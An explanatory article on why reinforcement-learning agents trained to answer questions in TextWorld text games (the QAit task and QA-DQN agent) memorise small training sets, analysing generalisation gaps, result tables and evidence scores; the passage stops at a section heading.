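# Why reinforcement-learning agents memorise small question sets

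## Training an agent to answer questions and testing it on new ones

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from reward. The agent takes actions in an environment and receives a score, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions which led to high scores become more likely. Much of the field's early fame came from video games and board games, but researchers have also used the method to train agents that look for information and then answer a question about what they found.

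In *Interactive Language Learning by Question Answering*, Yuan, Côté and colleagues (2019) placed agents in small text-based games, each set in a simulated house, and asked yes-or-no questions about the objects there. One agent trained on ten games until it answered every question about them correctly. The researchers then tested it on 500 new games, with one question each, and it got 51.8% right, compared with 49.6% for random guessing. Luck alone can move a score on 500 yes-or-no questions by about two points in either direction, so the agent was effectively no better than guessing. The few people who tried such questions on unfamiliar games answered them all correctly.

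The agent earned its perfect practice score by learning something that worked on those ten games but not on others. This is memorising, which means succeeding on a training item through something specific to that item that fails on new items. A training item is one question together with the game or document it concerns. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, uses multiplication to illustrate the difference between memorising and learning a procedure. Someone who has memorised the tables recalls the listed products quickly, but only someone who has learned the procedure can multiply a pair of numbers that the tables leave out. An agent that moves around a house could memorise the answer or a route to it, meaning a fixed string of commands that happens to reveal the evidence in one particular game.

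### One short game

Yuan and colleagues print a sample game whose question is "Is ghargh edible?" They replaced the object names in questions of this type with made-up ones so that agents couldn't answer from general knowledge, such as the fact that apples are edible. The player starts in a backyard with no ghargh in sight, goes south into the kitchen and finds a red one on the counter. The first attempt to eat it fails because the player has to pick it up first. The player takes it, eats it, and reads that it was not bad. The player then ends the exploration with a "wait" command and answers yes.

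The whole run, from the backyard to the answer, is an *episode*. Each command is an *action*, and the final answer also counts as one for simplicity. The text that the game prints after a command is an *observation*. The agent's *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability that it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The *reward* $r_t$ is a number that the agent receives for its action at step $t$, under rules set by the experiment's designer. The simplest scheme gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, so the agent goes many steps without a positive reward. Côté, Kádár and colleagues (2018), who introduced the generator behind these games in *TextWorld*, estimate that in most text games even a player on the best possible path receives a positive reward only once every 10 to 20 steps. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, as Yuan and colleagues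 did.

Training aims at the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = \sum_{j=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{\,j-t}\, r_j$$

Here $T$ is the number of actions in the episode and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the simple scheme that rewards only a correct answer, the sample player, who wastes three commands and answers with the eighth action, gets a return of $0.99^7 \approx 0.93$. A player who goes straight to the kitchen, takes the ghargh, eats it, stops and answers needs five actions and gets about 0.96.

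Suppose an agent stops in the backyard and says yes without looking. If the question is new, it will be right about half the time, and its average return will be just under 0.5, far less than it would get by looking. But if it has practised this question and remembers the answer, it will be right every time and collect 0.99, which is more than the efficient searcher gets. So on training questions, this reward slightly favours remembering over looking.

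The game also has *partial observability*, meaning that each observation reveals only part of the true state of the world. The game's internal record contains the position and condition of every object, while the text shown in the backyard does not even mention the kitchen counter. Côté and colleagues give the example of a locked blue chest, where the right move depends on whether the player picked up a blue key earlier, which the current text may not show. A good policy therefore has to depend on the history of the episode as well as the latest observation. Designers usually feed the agent its last few observations, or use a recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary forward from step to step. Murphy (2024) warns in *Reinforcement Learning* of a limitation directly relevant to question answering, which is that recurrent policies typically do not plan to gather information,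 because nothing in them explicitly represents what they are uncertain about.

Ordinary machine question answering avoids this problem because the program is given a document that contains the evidence along with each question. It uses *supervised learning*, in which a program trains on pairs of inputs and correct outputs. To put their games into this form, Yuan and colleagues scripted a walk through each game that was certain to pass the necessary evidence, joined all the text along the way into one document, and gave it to a standard reading model. The model correctly answered 93.2% of the held-out questions about objects' attributes, which were kept out of training and used only for testing. The comparison with the ten-game agent is loose, since the reading model trained on its own separate data, but it indicates that reading the evidence is fairly easy and that the agent's difficulty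 is in finding it.

A second, less obvious difference is that a supervised program trains on fixed data, while an agent's data depend on what it does. As Lyle notes, the situations an agent visits shift as its policy changes. An agent that never leaves the backyard never receives an example in which the kitchen is relevant to the answer.

### Two families of learning algorithm

A *value-based method* learns how much future reward each action brings and then takes the best one. The central quantity is the Q-value:

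$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

This is the average return (the symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for the average) when the agent starts in state $s$, takes action $a$, and lets policy $\pi$ choose every action after that; once the episode ends, all further rewards are zero. The best-known algorithm, Q-learning, starts from arbitrary estimates and corrects them after every action:

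$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\eta)\, Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \eta\, y, \qquad y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the state that follows, $a'$ ranges over the actions available there, and $\eta$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. The target $y$ uses slightly more information than the old estimate, because it includes a reward that the agent has actually received, and the update moves the estimate part of the way towards it. In the ghargh game, the first correct answer raises the estimate for answering yes at that point. On a later visit, a discounted share of that value is passed to the action just before it, and over many episodes the value spreads back to the door in the yard. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally picks one at random to keep trying alternatives. If the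 estimates are stored in a table, with one entry per state and action, learning one entry doesn't change the others, and the table is empty for a new game. The deep Q-network (DQN), and its refinements Double DQN and Rainbow, replace the table with a neural network, which gives an estimate for any text, though that estimate may be poor in an unfamiliar game.

A *policy-gradient method* skips the estimates and adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. Let $\theta$ be the adjustable numbers inside the network, $\pi_\theta$ the policy they produce, and $J(\theta)$ its average return. The oldest widely used algorithm of this family, REINFORCE, follows the gradient of $J$, the direction in which a small change of $\theta$ raises the return fastest:

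$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(G_t - b(s_t)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The last factor, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, is the change in $\theta$ that makes the chosen action $a_t$ more probable in state $s_t$. It is weighted by the return $G_t$ from that step on, minus a baseline $b(s_t)$, which is typically an estimate of the usual return from that state. So the algorithm plays an episode, then makes each action more likely if the return that followed exceeded the baseline and less likely if it fell short. This assigns credit coarsely. If the baseline is low, the sample player's meaningless first command becomes more likely along with the useful ones, and only averaging over many episodes removes this noise. A2C reduces the noise with a second learned component that estimates the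 value of each state, and GRPO is a variant common in training language models. The standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), covers both Q-learning and REINFORCE at length.

Both families improve only the return on the items the agent practises on. One agent might answer every question about the ten games by walking to the object and testing it, while another answers them all from memory. Neither family's update rule contains a term that favours the first agent. If training produces a policy that works on new questions, the cause must be something other than the update rule, such as the supply of training items or the design of the reward.

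### Measuring success on new questions

Researchers divide their questions into three sets. The agent practises on the *training set*. Researchers use the *development set* (dev set) to choose among trained versions of the model, such as checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in training. They use the *test set* only for the final measurement. Choosing and measuring require separate questions because the version that scores highest is often there partly by luck. If twenty agents guess independently on the same 500 yes-or-no questions, the best of them will typically score about 54%, which would make guessing look slightly successful if reported as the result. On a fresh test set, the same agent would score about 50%.

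*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) states the strict form of the test. The training and test items do not overlap, both come from the same distribution, and the agent gets no further training before it faces the test items. The difference between the two scores is the *generalisation gap*. In the notation of Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, slightly simplified, a policy $\pi$ has the gap

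$$\mathrm{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - R(\pi, C_{\text{test}})$$

where $R(\pi, C)$ is the average return of $\pi$ over the items in the set $C$. For question answering it is more natural to put accuracy in place of return, so that the gap is accuracy on training items minus accuracy on held-out questions from the same distribution. The agent that practised on ten games has a gap of 48.2 percentage points.

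A large gap between training and held-out accuracy is a clear sign of memorising, but a small gap is much harder to interpret. Suppose that two agents answer multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing scores 25%. Agent A gets 95% of its training questions right and 50% of the held-out ones, while Agent B gets 30% and 28%. Agent B's gap is only 2 points, against 45 for Agent A, because Agent B has learned next to nothing. Agent A has memorised a great deal, but it is still the better choice for answering new questions, which it gets right at twice the rate of chance.

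If the questions are yes-or-no, Agent A's 50% is no better than guessing, and its 95% in training rests entirely on things that do not transfer to new questions. The gap between training and held-out accuracy should therefore be reported with the held-out accuracy and the score that guessing would get. Using the gap also assumes that the two sets are equally hard, since an easier test set shrinks it without any change in the agent.

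Kirk and colleagues make the same objection, that a random policy is likely to have a gap of zero, but they still see a use for the measure. Benchmark tasks in reinforcement learning are often very different from the tasks people eventually want done. An agent with a small gap may then be the safer choice, even if its test score is somewhat lower, because its performance in use is less likely to differ from its performance in training. That argument applies only when the training performance is worth preserving, and Agent B's is not. Kirk and colleagues recommend putting test performance first and using the gap as a supplement.

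### What counts as new

"New" can mean several things, and an agent may cope with one and not another. The easiest case is a new question of the same type from the same generator, with another invented word or another arrangement of objects. The 500 held-out games were of this sort, and what follows is mainly about this case. A new type of question is harder. An agent that has only ever had to say where objects are has had no reason to learn that it can find out whether something is edible by trying to eat it. A new environment, with places, commands or rules that the training games never contained, is usually the hardest.

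Researchers often treat every generated game as a separate environment. Murphy, for example, distinguishes generalising across states within one environment from generalising across environments, and counts each newly generated level of a video game as a new environment. By that usage, the held-out houses are new environments too. The argument here depends on whether a test item comes from the same distribution as the training items, as a new house from the same generator does and an office building with different commands does not.

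Failure means different things in these cases. Kirk and colleagues point out that, without some assumption about what training and test have in common, it is easy to construct problems on which no agent could generalise. An agent that fails in the office building may simply have lacked the relevant experience. That explanation does not apply to the agent that scored 51.8%, because its test games had the same rules and commands as its training games, and the procedure that would have answered the old questions would also have answered the new ones.

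## What agents trained on a few text games do with new questions

The agent that scored 51.8% came from a larger experiment by Yuan and colleagues, who trained agents with three value-based algorithms on training sets of six sizes. They asked the agents three types of question and tested them in houses the agents had never entered. They named the task QAit (Question Answering with Interactive Text), and later researchers have reused its games and test questions.

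### The houses and the questions

The TextWorld generator lays out the rooms of a house, connects them and places objects in them. On a *fixed map*, the house has the same six rooms in the same arrangement, and only the objects change from game to game. On a *random map*, the house has between two and twelve rooms, and the layout changes as well. The number of objects is three to six times the number of rooms, so a six-room house holds 18 to 36. The rules are the same in every game. For instance, cooking raw chicken makes it edible, and no heat source is drinkable.

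The player types commands of up to three words (an action, a modifier and an object), such as "open wooden door". The word lists for an average game allow about 8,400 such combinations, but Furman, Toledo and colleagues (2022), in *A Sequence Modelling Approach to Question Answering in Text-Based Games*, report that a game accepts only about eight at any one moment. After 80 commands the game ends and the player has to answer the question.

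*Location* questions ask where something is ("Where is the can of soda?"). The right answer is whatever directly holds the object, so if the can is in a fridge in the kitchen, the answer is "fridge" rather than "kitchen".

*Existence* questions ask whether the house contains something ("Is there a raw egg in the world?"). The player can answer yes after finding one raw egg, but has to search every room and open every container to be sure the answer is no.

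*Attribute* questions ask about one of nine properties, such as being edible, sharp or portable. Answering them usually requires an experiment as well as a search. To confirm that an unfamiliar object is a heat source, the player has to find it, bring something raw to it and try to cook. The made-up names appear only in this type of question, and they don't stop an agent from memorising a fixed set of games. Each time a game is repeated, "ghargh" refers to the same object, so an agent can learn that the answer for ghargh is yes.

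The limited training sets contain 1, 2, 10, 100 or 500 games, each with many questions. Toledo explains in *Interactive Question Answering Generalisation in Text-based Environments* that the generator writes the questions while the agent plays, so a training set limits the number of houses, not directly the number of questions. A house with 27 objects and nine attributes could supply up to about 240 attribute questions. In the *unlimited* setting, the generator builds a new house each time. More than $10^{40}$ different games are possible on the fixed map alone, so an agent will almost never see the same game twice. Each question type has its own 500 held-out games on each kind of map.

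### An agent in three parts

Yuan and colleagues built an agent called QA-DQN, which has an encoder, a command generator and a question answerer.

The encoder is a small neural network that converts the question, the latest observation, the previous command and the game's response to that command into lists of numbers that the other two parts can use. It starts with word vectors that other researchers had trained on web text, which place words with similar uses near each other. The agent learns everything else from the games.

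The command generator estimates a Q-value for every action word, every modifier and every object word, and adds up the three:

$$Q(\text{command}) = Q_{\text{action}} + Q_{\text{modifier}} + Q_{\text{object}}$$

Scoring each word separately saves the agent from scoring thousands of whole commands, but it means "eat" contributes the same value whether the object is an apple or a table. This probably isn't the agent's main handicap. Toledo, Buys and Shock (2023), in *Policy-based Reinforcement Learning for Generalisation in Interactive Text-based Environments*, tried letting each word depend on the words before it, and the value-based agents did not improve. The command generator learns from two bonuses, one for reaching new observations and one for stopping when it has the evidence. Neither depends on whether the agent then answers correctly.

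The question answerer takes over when the agent issues "wait" or runs out of commands. It learns by supervised learning from stored examples, each with a final observation, a question and the correct answer. It receives only the final observation and the question, so if the question is about a soda and the agent stops two rooms past it, the answerer lacks the evidence it needs.

The form of the answer also affects what the agent can memorise. For a yes-or-no question, the answerer outputs a probability for each of the two answers, which it can learn from the question alone. For a location question, it must pick a word from the final observation. Even if the agent has learned to associate the can of soda with the shed, it can answer "shed" only if that word is in the text it is reading when it stops. To score well on practised location questions, it has to learn where to go in each house.

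Yuan and colleagues trained QA-DQN with DQN, Double DQN and Rainbow. Toledo explains that Double DQN was developed because DQN tends to overestimate Q-values. DQN's learning target uses the highest of several uncertain estimates, which is often too high. Double DQN reduces this bias by using one network to choose the action and another to estimate its value. Rainbow adds several refinements, including random noise inside the network that makes the agent try more actions. Rainbow had the best results on Atari video games at the time, so these were strong algorithms for 2019. Each agent trained for about 200,000 episodes. The researchers ran every configuration three times and tested the run with the highest training accuracy.

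### Accuracy in familiar and unfamiliar houses

The table gives Yuan and colleagues' fixed-map results as percentages, with training accuracy first and held-out accuracy second. Training accuracy is an average over recent play.

| Training games | Algorithm | Location | Existence | Attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DQN | 97.2 / 12.2 | 100 / 62.8 | 100 / 50.0 |
| 1 | Double DQN | 96.0 / 15.6 | 100 / 62.4 | 100 / 49.8 |
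| 1 | Rainbow | 56.2 / 16.4 | 100 / 61.6 | 100 / 51.6 |
| 2 | DQN | 69.8 / 16.8 | 94.8 / 57.4 | 100 / 51.0 |
| 2 | Double DQN | 70.2 / 17.2 | 88.2 / 55.0 | 100 / 50.8 |
| 2 | Rainbow | 73.4 / 16.0 | 87.8 / 61.6 | 100 / 52.4 |
| 10 | DQN | 65.4 / 18.0 | 82.2 / 56.8 | 100 / 51.8 |
| 10 | Double DQN | 60.8 / 18.8 | 84.2 / 56.6 | 100 / 51.6 |
| 10 | Rainbow | 61.6 / 15.6 | 76.8 / 59.0 | 99.8 / 52.0 |
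| 100 | DQN | 49.8 / 19.4 | 75.6 / 61.4 | 83.8 / 49.8 |
| 100 | Double DQN | 45.6 / 16.8 | 76.8 / 65.0 | 87.8 / 52.8 |
| 100 | Rainbow | 34.0 / 15.6 | 76.2 / 60.2 | 92.4 / 52.4 |
| 500 | DQN | 43.0 / 22.4 | 74.2 / 67.4 | 70.0 / 53.4 |
| 500 | Double DQN | 40.6 / 21.8 | 73.4 / 62.6 | 71.4 / 50.8 |
| 500 | Rainbow | 35.8 / 19.0 | 76.8 / 65.6 | 73.6 / 49.6 |
| Unlimited | DQN | 30.0 / 21.6 | 75.2 / 66.2 | 56.2 / 51.4 |
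| Unlimited | Double DQN | 31.8 / 25.8 | 74.4 / 62.8 | 57.2 / 48.0 |
| Unlimited | Rainbow | 31.6 / 28.0 | 73.4 / 69.2 | 56.6 / 51.4 |
| None | Random guessing | – / 2.7 | – / 49.7 | – / 49.6 |
| None | People | – / 100 | – / 100 | – / 100 |

The attribute column shows the clearest case of memorising. After training on one game, DQN answers every training question correctly and exactly half of the new ones. All three algorithms score at or near 100% in training with up to ten games. But no held-out score in the column, for any algorithm or number of games, is far enough from 50% to rule out guessing.

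On location questions, DQN trained on ten games gets 65.4% in familiar houses and 18.0% in new ones. Random guessing gets 2.7%, but that baseline is much too easy to beat because the guesser picks from the names of all the objects in the game. Toledo and colleagues counted the correct answers in the test set and found that, although the rules allow an answer like "fridge", the answer to every fixed-map location question was one of the six rooms or the player's own inventory. The most common answer, the shed, was correct 89 times in 500, so a program that always replied "shed" would score 17.8%. An agent that read the description of only one room would do about equally well, since it would find the object roughly one time in six. Agents trained on 100 games or fewer score between 12.2% and 19.4% on held-out location questions, which is not evidence that they learned to search an unfamiliar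 house. Rainbow reaches 28.0% with unlimited games, which is clearly better but still poor.

Scores on existence questions need a similar correction. Guessing would score 50%, but an agent that looks around one room and says yes only if it sees the object would score about 58%. It would correctly answer all the questions where the answer is no, about half the total, and about a sixth of the others. The trained agents score between 55.0% and 69.2% in new houses. Those trained on ten games or fewer score between 55% and 63%, so most of their advantage over guessing could come from looking around one room. The higher scores with more games require something else, which could be better searching or knowledge of which objects are common, since existence questions use ordinary names.

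The results on random maps follow the same pattern. DQN trained on two random-map games correctly answers 99.0% of the location questions it practised and 14.8% of new ones. With ten games, the figures are 81.8% and 15.6%. Training accuracy tends to be a little higher than on fixed maps because some of the houses are very small.

Yuan and colleagues recruited 21 people and drew four games for each combination of question type and map, all of them new to the participants. The participants answered everything correctly except attribute questions on random maps, where they scored 75%. Each score averages only three people, so if all three answered all four questions, 75% means three mistakes in twelve answers. The human scores are too imprecise for fine comparisons, but they show that an unfamiliar house contains what a player needs to answer the question and that 80 commands are generally enough.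 The reading model described earlier also did well on the other two question types, scoring 86.4% on location and 89.9% on existence.

### When the games never repeat

Training these agents on an unlimited supply of games that never repeat mostly doesn't teach them to search, so memorising is not the only obstacle. For DQN on location questions, the gap between training and held-out accuracy shrinks from 85.0 points with one game to 8.4 with unlimited games. Nearly nine tenths of that reduction comes from a 67.2-point fall in training accuracy, which had rested on memory, while held-out accuracy rises by only 9.4 points. On attribute questions, the gap shrinks from 50.0 points to 4.8, and held-out accuracy rises by 1.4 points, which could be due to chance.

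So the agents failed to learn the general procedure even when memorising was practically impossible. Memorising explains their high scores on small training sets, but it can't fully explain their low scores on new questions. Yuan and colleagues blame the low scores on how hard it is to gather the evidence, especially for attributes that take a long series of commands to verify, and they suggest rewarding the agent for intermediate steps. They also expected longer training to help. Their experiment does not separate these possibilities, because every agent had about the same number of episodes.

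In the unlimited setting, an agent almost never sees a game twice, so its training score cannot come from remembering particular games. DQN still scores 8.4 points higher in training than in testing on location questions and 9.0 points higher on existence questions. Part of this gap may come from choosing the run with the best training score. A gap of this size in QAit is therefore weak evidence of memorising. DQN's gap on existence questions is 6.8 points with 500 games, which is smaller than either of these, but 25.4 points with ten games, which is much larger.

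It is harder to explain why DQN, with unlimited games on random maps, scored 81.2% on attribute questions in training but only 50.6% on the test set. Yuan and colleagues suggest that in small houses the agent more often completes part of the task by chance, and so learns skills it can reuse. But the held-out random maps also include small houses, so those skills should have raised the test score too. A regularity found only in the training questions would produce this gap, but they do not identify one.

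### Later agents

QA-DQN is a small network from 2019 that had to learn almost everything about houses and commands from the games themselves. Later agents have improved on some of its results, but a more modern design was not enough on its own. Furman and colleagues used recordings of random play in the 500-game setting to train a Decision Transformer, a network that learns to predict the next command given how much reward is still to be collected. One version also had a question answerer based on BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text. On fixed maps, this version scored 23.2% on location questions, 62.6% on existence and 52.4% on attributes, about level with DQN. Poor reading is unlikely to explain these scores, because the BERT component answered 98.7% of location questions correctly on held-out recorded episodes, whereas the agent usually stopped in the wrong place.

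Changing the learning algorithm made a much bigger difference. Toledo and colleagues used a policy-gradient method to raise held-out accuracy on fixed-map location questions to 98.0% in the unlimited setting, although accuracy on attribute questions stayed at the level of guessing.

Language models that start with broad knowledge from pretraining can also learn to play unfamiliar TextWorld games. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on quests, in which the player has to achieve a goal instead of answering a question. On held-out quests with two rooms, three objects and a four-step solution, its success rate rose from 17% before training to 88% afterwards. With eight rooms and twelve objects, it rose from 3% to 51%. The researchers generated varied games for training, so this is evidence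 that reinforcement learning can teach such a model a procedure that works in new games, but we can't infer from it what the model would have learned from only ten games.

The strongest current language models do well in generated text games without extra training. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested leading models with *TALES*, a test suite whose creators include two of QAit's designers, and found that they perform strongly on synthetic games, including ten TextWorld cooking games. In a generated house, a language model starts with much of the knowledge that QA-DQN had to learn through reward, such as that soda is often in the fridge and that a knife is for cutting. On games that people wrote for other people to enjoy, which are often far longer and follow less predictable rules, even the best model got less than 25% of the available points within 100 steps.

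## How an agent earns reward without finding the evidence

An agent can answer a practised question correctly by finding the evidence or by remembering the answer, and its accuracy is the same either way. To distinguish these, Yuan and colleagues recorded whether each agent had the evidence in view when it stopped. Their sufficient-information score runs from 0 to 1 and also serves as a reward during training, where it is called the sufficient-information bonus.

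### Scoring the evidence

For a location question, the score is 1 if the object asked about appears in the agent's final observation, and 0 if it doesn't. If the question is about a can of soda, an agent that walks past the can and stops in the next room scores 0. This scoring suits QA-DQN, whose question answerer reads only the final observation.

For an existence question whose correct answer is yes, the object again has to appear in the final observation. If the correct answer is no, there is nothing to find, so the score is the fraction of the house the agent has explored, counting the rooms visited and containers opened.

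For attribute questions, Yuan and colleagues listed the experiments that settle each attribute. The agent can learn whether something is edible by holding it and trying to eat it, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Failing to pick the object up also settles the question, because everything edible in these games is portable. Picking it up successfully doesn't, so the player in the ghargh game scores 0 after taking the ghargh and 1 after eating it. One attempt to take an object shows whether it is portable, but to check whether an object is a heat source, the agent has to stand next to it with something raw in hand and try to cook.

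Because these experiments are hard to complete by chance, Yuan and colleagues added two small extras to the attribute bonus: 0.1 for having seen the object and up to 0.1 for exploring. An agent that looks around one of six rooms and stops will see the object about one time in six and explore at most about a sixth of the house, so the extras alone bring its average to roughly 0.03. DQN's published attribute scores in new houses on the fixed map lie between 0.014 and 0.035. If these scores include the extras, as the paper's appendix suggests, DQN could have earned them without a single successful experiment.

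The agent can also find evidence that the score doesn't count. A description that places the ghargh on a counter strongly suggests that it is portable, but the agent gets no credit until it tries to take the ghargh.

### Accuracy with and without evidence

Let $s$ be the share of episodes in which the agent stops with the evidence, $a_1$ its accuracy in those episodes, and $a_0$ its accuracy in the rest. Its overall accuracy is then

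$$A = s\,a_1 + (1-s)\,a_0$$

For location questions, the average sufficient-information score is exactly the share $s$. For the other two types it only approximates $s$, because a half-explored house with no raw egg in it counts as half an episode with evidence, and the attribute extras raise the score slightly.

The equation has two unknowns, $a_1$ and $a_0$, so $A$ and $s$ don't always determine them. They do when $A = 1$, because neither unknown can be above 1. After training on ten fixed-map games, DQN answered 100% of its practised attribute questions correctly with a score of $s = 0.055$. Both $a_1$ and $a_0$ must therefore be 1, so the agent was right every time in the roughly 94% of episodes where it had no evidence. If it had guessed in those episodes, its accuracy could not have exceeded $0.055 + 0.945 \times 0.5 \approx 0.53$.

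In new houses, the same agent answered 51.8% of questions correctly with a score of 0.030. Even if it was always right when it had evidence, its accuracy without evidence was $(0.518 - 0.030)/0.970 \approx 0.50$. It had memorised the answers to the practised questions and could only guess the others. Yuan and colleagues reach the same conclusion from perfect training accuracy combined with a near-zero score.

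The location results are different. DQN's training accuracy and training score are both 0.654. Several combinations of $a_1$ and $a_0$ could produce one such match, but DQN's two numbers agree to three decimal places at every training-set size on the fixed map. The only plausible explanation is that $a_1 = 1$ and $a_0 = 0$, meaning the agent was right whenever it stopped in view of the object and wrong otherwise. In new houses the score falls to 0.188 and accuracy to 18.0%. Failing to reach the object accounts for 46.6 of the 47.4 points of lost accuracy.

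The table shows the calculation for this agent on all three question types, with accuracies as percentages. The estimates of accuracy without evidence assume that the agent always answers correctly when it has the evidence, except on location questions in new houses, where they assume it almost always does.

| Question type | Houses | Accuracy | Evidence score | Accuracy without evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
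| Location | Practised | 65.4 | 0.654 | 0 |
| Location | New | 18.0 | 0.188 | about 0 |
| Existence | Practised | 82.2 | 0.390 | about 71 |
| Existence | New | 56.8 | 0.156 | about 49 |
| Attribute | Practised | 100 | 0.055 | 100 |
| Attribute | New | 51.8 | 0.030 | about 50 |

Existence questions fall between the other two types. The agent had the evidence more often in houses it had practised in, but it was also right much more often when it lacked the evidence, so it probably used both kinds of memory.

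### Stored answers and stored routes

An agent that has memorised an answer can give it without leaving the backyard, while one that has memorised only a route must still go to the evidence and read the answer off the screen.

On the fixed map, the way to the shed is the same in every house, so the agent only has to remember which house has the soda in the shed. In a new house, that memory points to the right room only about one time in six, which is close to the observed score of 0.188. A general search procedure would have worked equally well in new houses, so most of the agent's success in practised houses must come from something specific to those houses. Moving the soda to another room of a practised house would test this more directly, because an agent with a stored route should go to the old room.

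A high evidence score in training does not prove that an agent can search. A DQN agent trained on a single house stopped in view of the object 97.2% of the time in that house, but only 16.0% of the time in new houses. Agents trained with methods that are not value-based can also memorise routes. When Toledo and colleagues trained an agent with REINFORCE on ten fixed-map games, it found every object in the training houses but only 24.4% of the objects in new ones.

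Agents with identical accuracy can also behave very differently. After training on existence questions in one house, DQN, Double DQN and Rainbow all answered every practised question correctly, but their evidence scores were 0.881, 0.647 and 0.187. DQN usually went to the object or toured the house, while Rainbow relied mostly on memorised answers. This difference had almost no effect in new houses, where all three got about 62% right and none had an evidence score above 0.15.

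The DQN agent scored 81.2% in training on attribute questions about random maps, even though its games never repeated. Yuan and colleagues suggested that small houses had helped it learn parts of the task. But its evidence score in training was only 0.055, so it was right about 80% of the time without having carried out a conclusive experiment. This is hard to reconcile with their suggestion, and the agent must have inferred the answers from something in the training questions or the text.

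### Reading the evidence once the agent has it

Yuan and colleagues estimate that DQN, after training on ten fixed-map games, answers 95.7% of held-out location questions correctly when it has the evidence. It stopped in view of the object in 94 of 500 games and gave 90 correct answers. The estimate assumes that all 90 came from those 94 games, which is reasonable because the answerer has to pick a word from the text in front of it, and the right room's name will rarely be there if the agent is somewhere else. With unlimited training games, the estimate rises to 100%.

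The same calculation for the agent that trained on a single house gives 61 correct answers out of 80, or 76%. Very narrow training therefore harms reading somewhat, but even perfect reading would have raised that agent's accuracy only from 12.2% to 16.0%.

The reading can't be very demanding for the other question types either. The supervised reading model described earlier scored between 86.4% and 93.2% on the text of a scripted walk, even though it was an off-the-shelf model from 2016 that works largely by matching words in the question with words in the document. For attribute questions, the script had already performed the experiment, so the model only had to read the result.

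This control shows that a model can learn to read the evidence, but not that QA-DQN's answerer had learned to do so. On attribute questions, the answerer almost never received evidence during training, so it might have answered wrongly even if someone had guided the agent through the right experiment in a new house.

In *Interactive Question Answering*, Furman separated reading from searching by changing only the component that reads the text and answers. On fixed-map location questions, the Decision Transformer agent described earlier had the evidence in 23.2% of the test games (its evidence score), but its own simple answering component got only 16.8% of the answers right. When Furman replaced that component with a BERT reader, accuracy rose to 23.2%, the same as the evidence score. The better reader added 6.4 points but could not help in the other 76.8% of games, because the agent had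 stopped in the wrong place. On random maps, BERT's accuracy of 27.0% was slightly above the evidence score of 26.4%. Furman attributes this to the reader's access to text from earlier in the episode, which the score does not count.

In visual environments too, the ability to read evidence can carry over to new scenes better than the ability to find it. In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) trained separate networks for navigation and question answering in simulated indoor scenes. The question-answering network, which received a complete map of the objects in the scene, scored 89.3% in familiar scenes and 88.3% in unfamiliar ones. The navigation network had to reach a fridge, a garbage can or a microwave, and its success rate fell from 77.7% in familiar scenes to 18.1% in unfamiliar ones. It learned by imitating the best possible moves, without any reward. The problem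 can therefore occur without reinforcement learning, though reinforcement learning may make it worse.

### How the answerer learns without evidence

QA-DQN's question answerer could learn answers without evidence because of the way its training examples reach it. With the DQN algorithm, training runs as follows:

1. The generator supplies a house and a question, and the agent receives the opening text.
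2. The encoder combines the text with the question, and the command generator picks a command. All commands are random at first, and the random share falls to one in ten over the first 100,000 episodes.
3. The game prints a response. The program saves the old text, the command, the reward and the new text in a memory that holds up to 500,000 such steps.
4. After every 20 commands, the program draws 64 saved steps at random and uses them to correct the Q-values. It also draws a batch of saved question-answering examples and trains the answerer on them.
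5. When the agent issues "wait" or runs out of commands, the answerer gives an answer, and the command generator receives the sufficient-information bonus.
6. The program saves the final observation, the question and the correct answer as a new example for the answerer.

According to Yuan and colleagues, the last step happens after every episode, whether or not the agent found evidence. Suppose the question is whether ghargh is edible, and the agent stops in the backyard. The program saves a description of the backyard, the question and the answer "yes". The description contains no evidence about whether ghargh is edible, so the answerer can get this example right only by linking "yes" to the word "ghargh", perhaps together with some detail that identifies the house.

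An agent trained on a small question set has many chances to memorise the answers. Ten houses supply up to about 2,400 attribute questions, and training lasts about 200,000 episodes, so each question comes up roughly 80 times. When every house is new, memorising an answer is useless because the same question will not come up again.

An agent can earn reward without finding the evidence mainly on yes-or-no questions. For a location question, the answerer has to select a word from the final observation, so it can't learn anything from the example if the right word isn't there.

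The released program may differ from Yuan and colleagues' description. Toledo, who worked from the program, describes a training loop that saves an example only if the agent "ended up in correct state", but does not define that state. If this is accurate, the answerer saw fewer examples without evidence than Yuan and colleagues' description implies. It could still have memorised the answers. At a score of 0.055, about 11,000 of the 200,000 episodes would have supplied evidence, an average of four to five for each of the 2,400 questions. An answerer can learn to associate ghargh with "yes" from a text that describes someone eating ghargh, just as it can from a description of a backyard.

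Yuan, Fu and colleagues (2019) use the stricter rule in *Interactive Machine Comprehension with Information Seeking Agents*, for a later agent built on QA-DQN. In their task, *iMRC*, the agent uncovers a hidden document one sentence at a time, and they save an example only when the final observation contains the correct answer. This removes the examples from which an answerer can learn only the answer, but the answerer can still memorise the remaining examples without using the evidence in them. The rule is easy to apply in iMRC because every answer is a phrase from the document. For QAit's yes-or-no questions, the designers would have to filter by the sufficient-information score instead, because the word "yes" does not normally appear in a description of a kitchen.

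### What the bonuses reward

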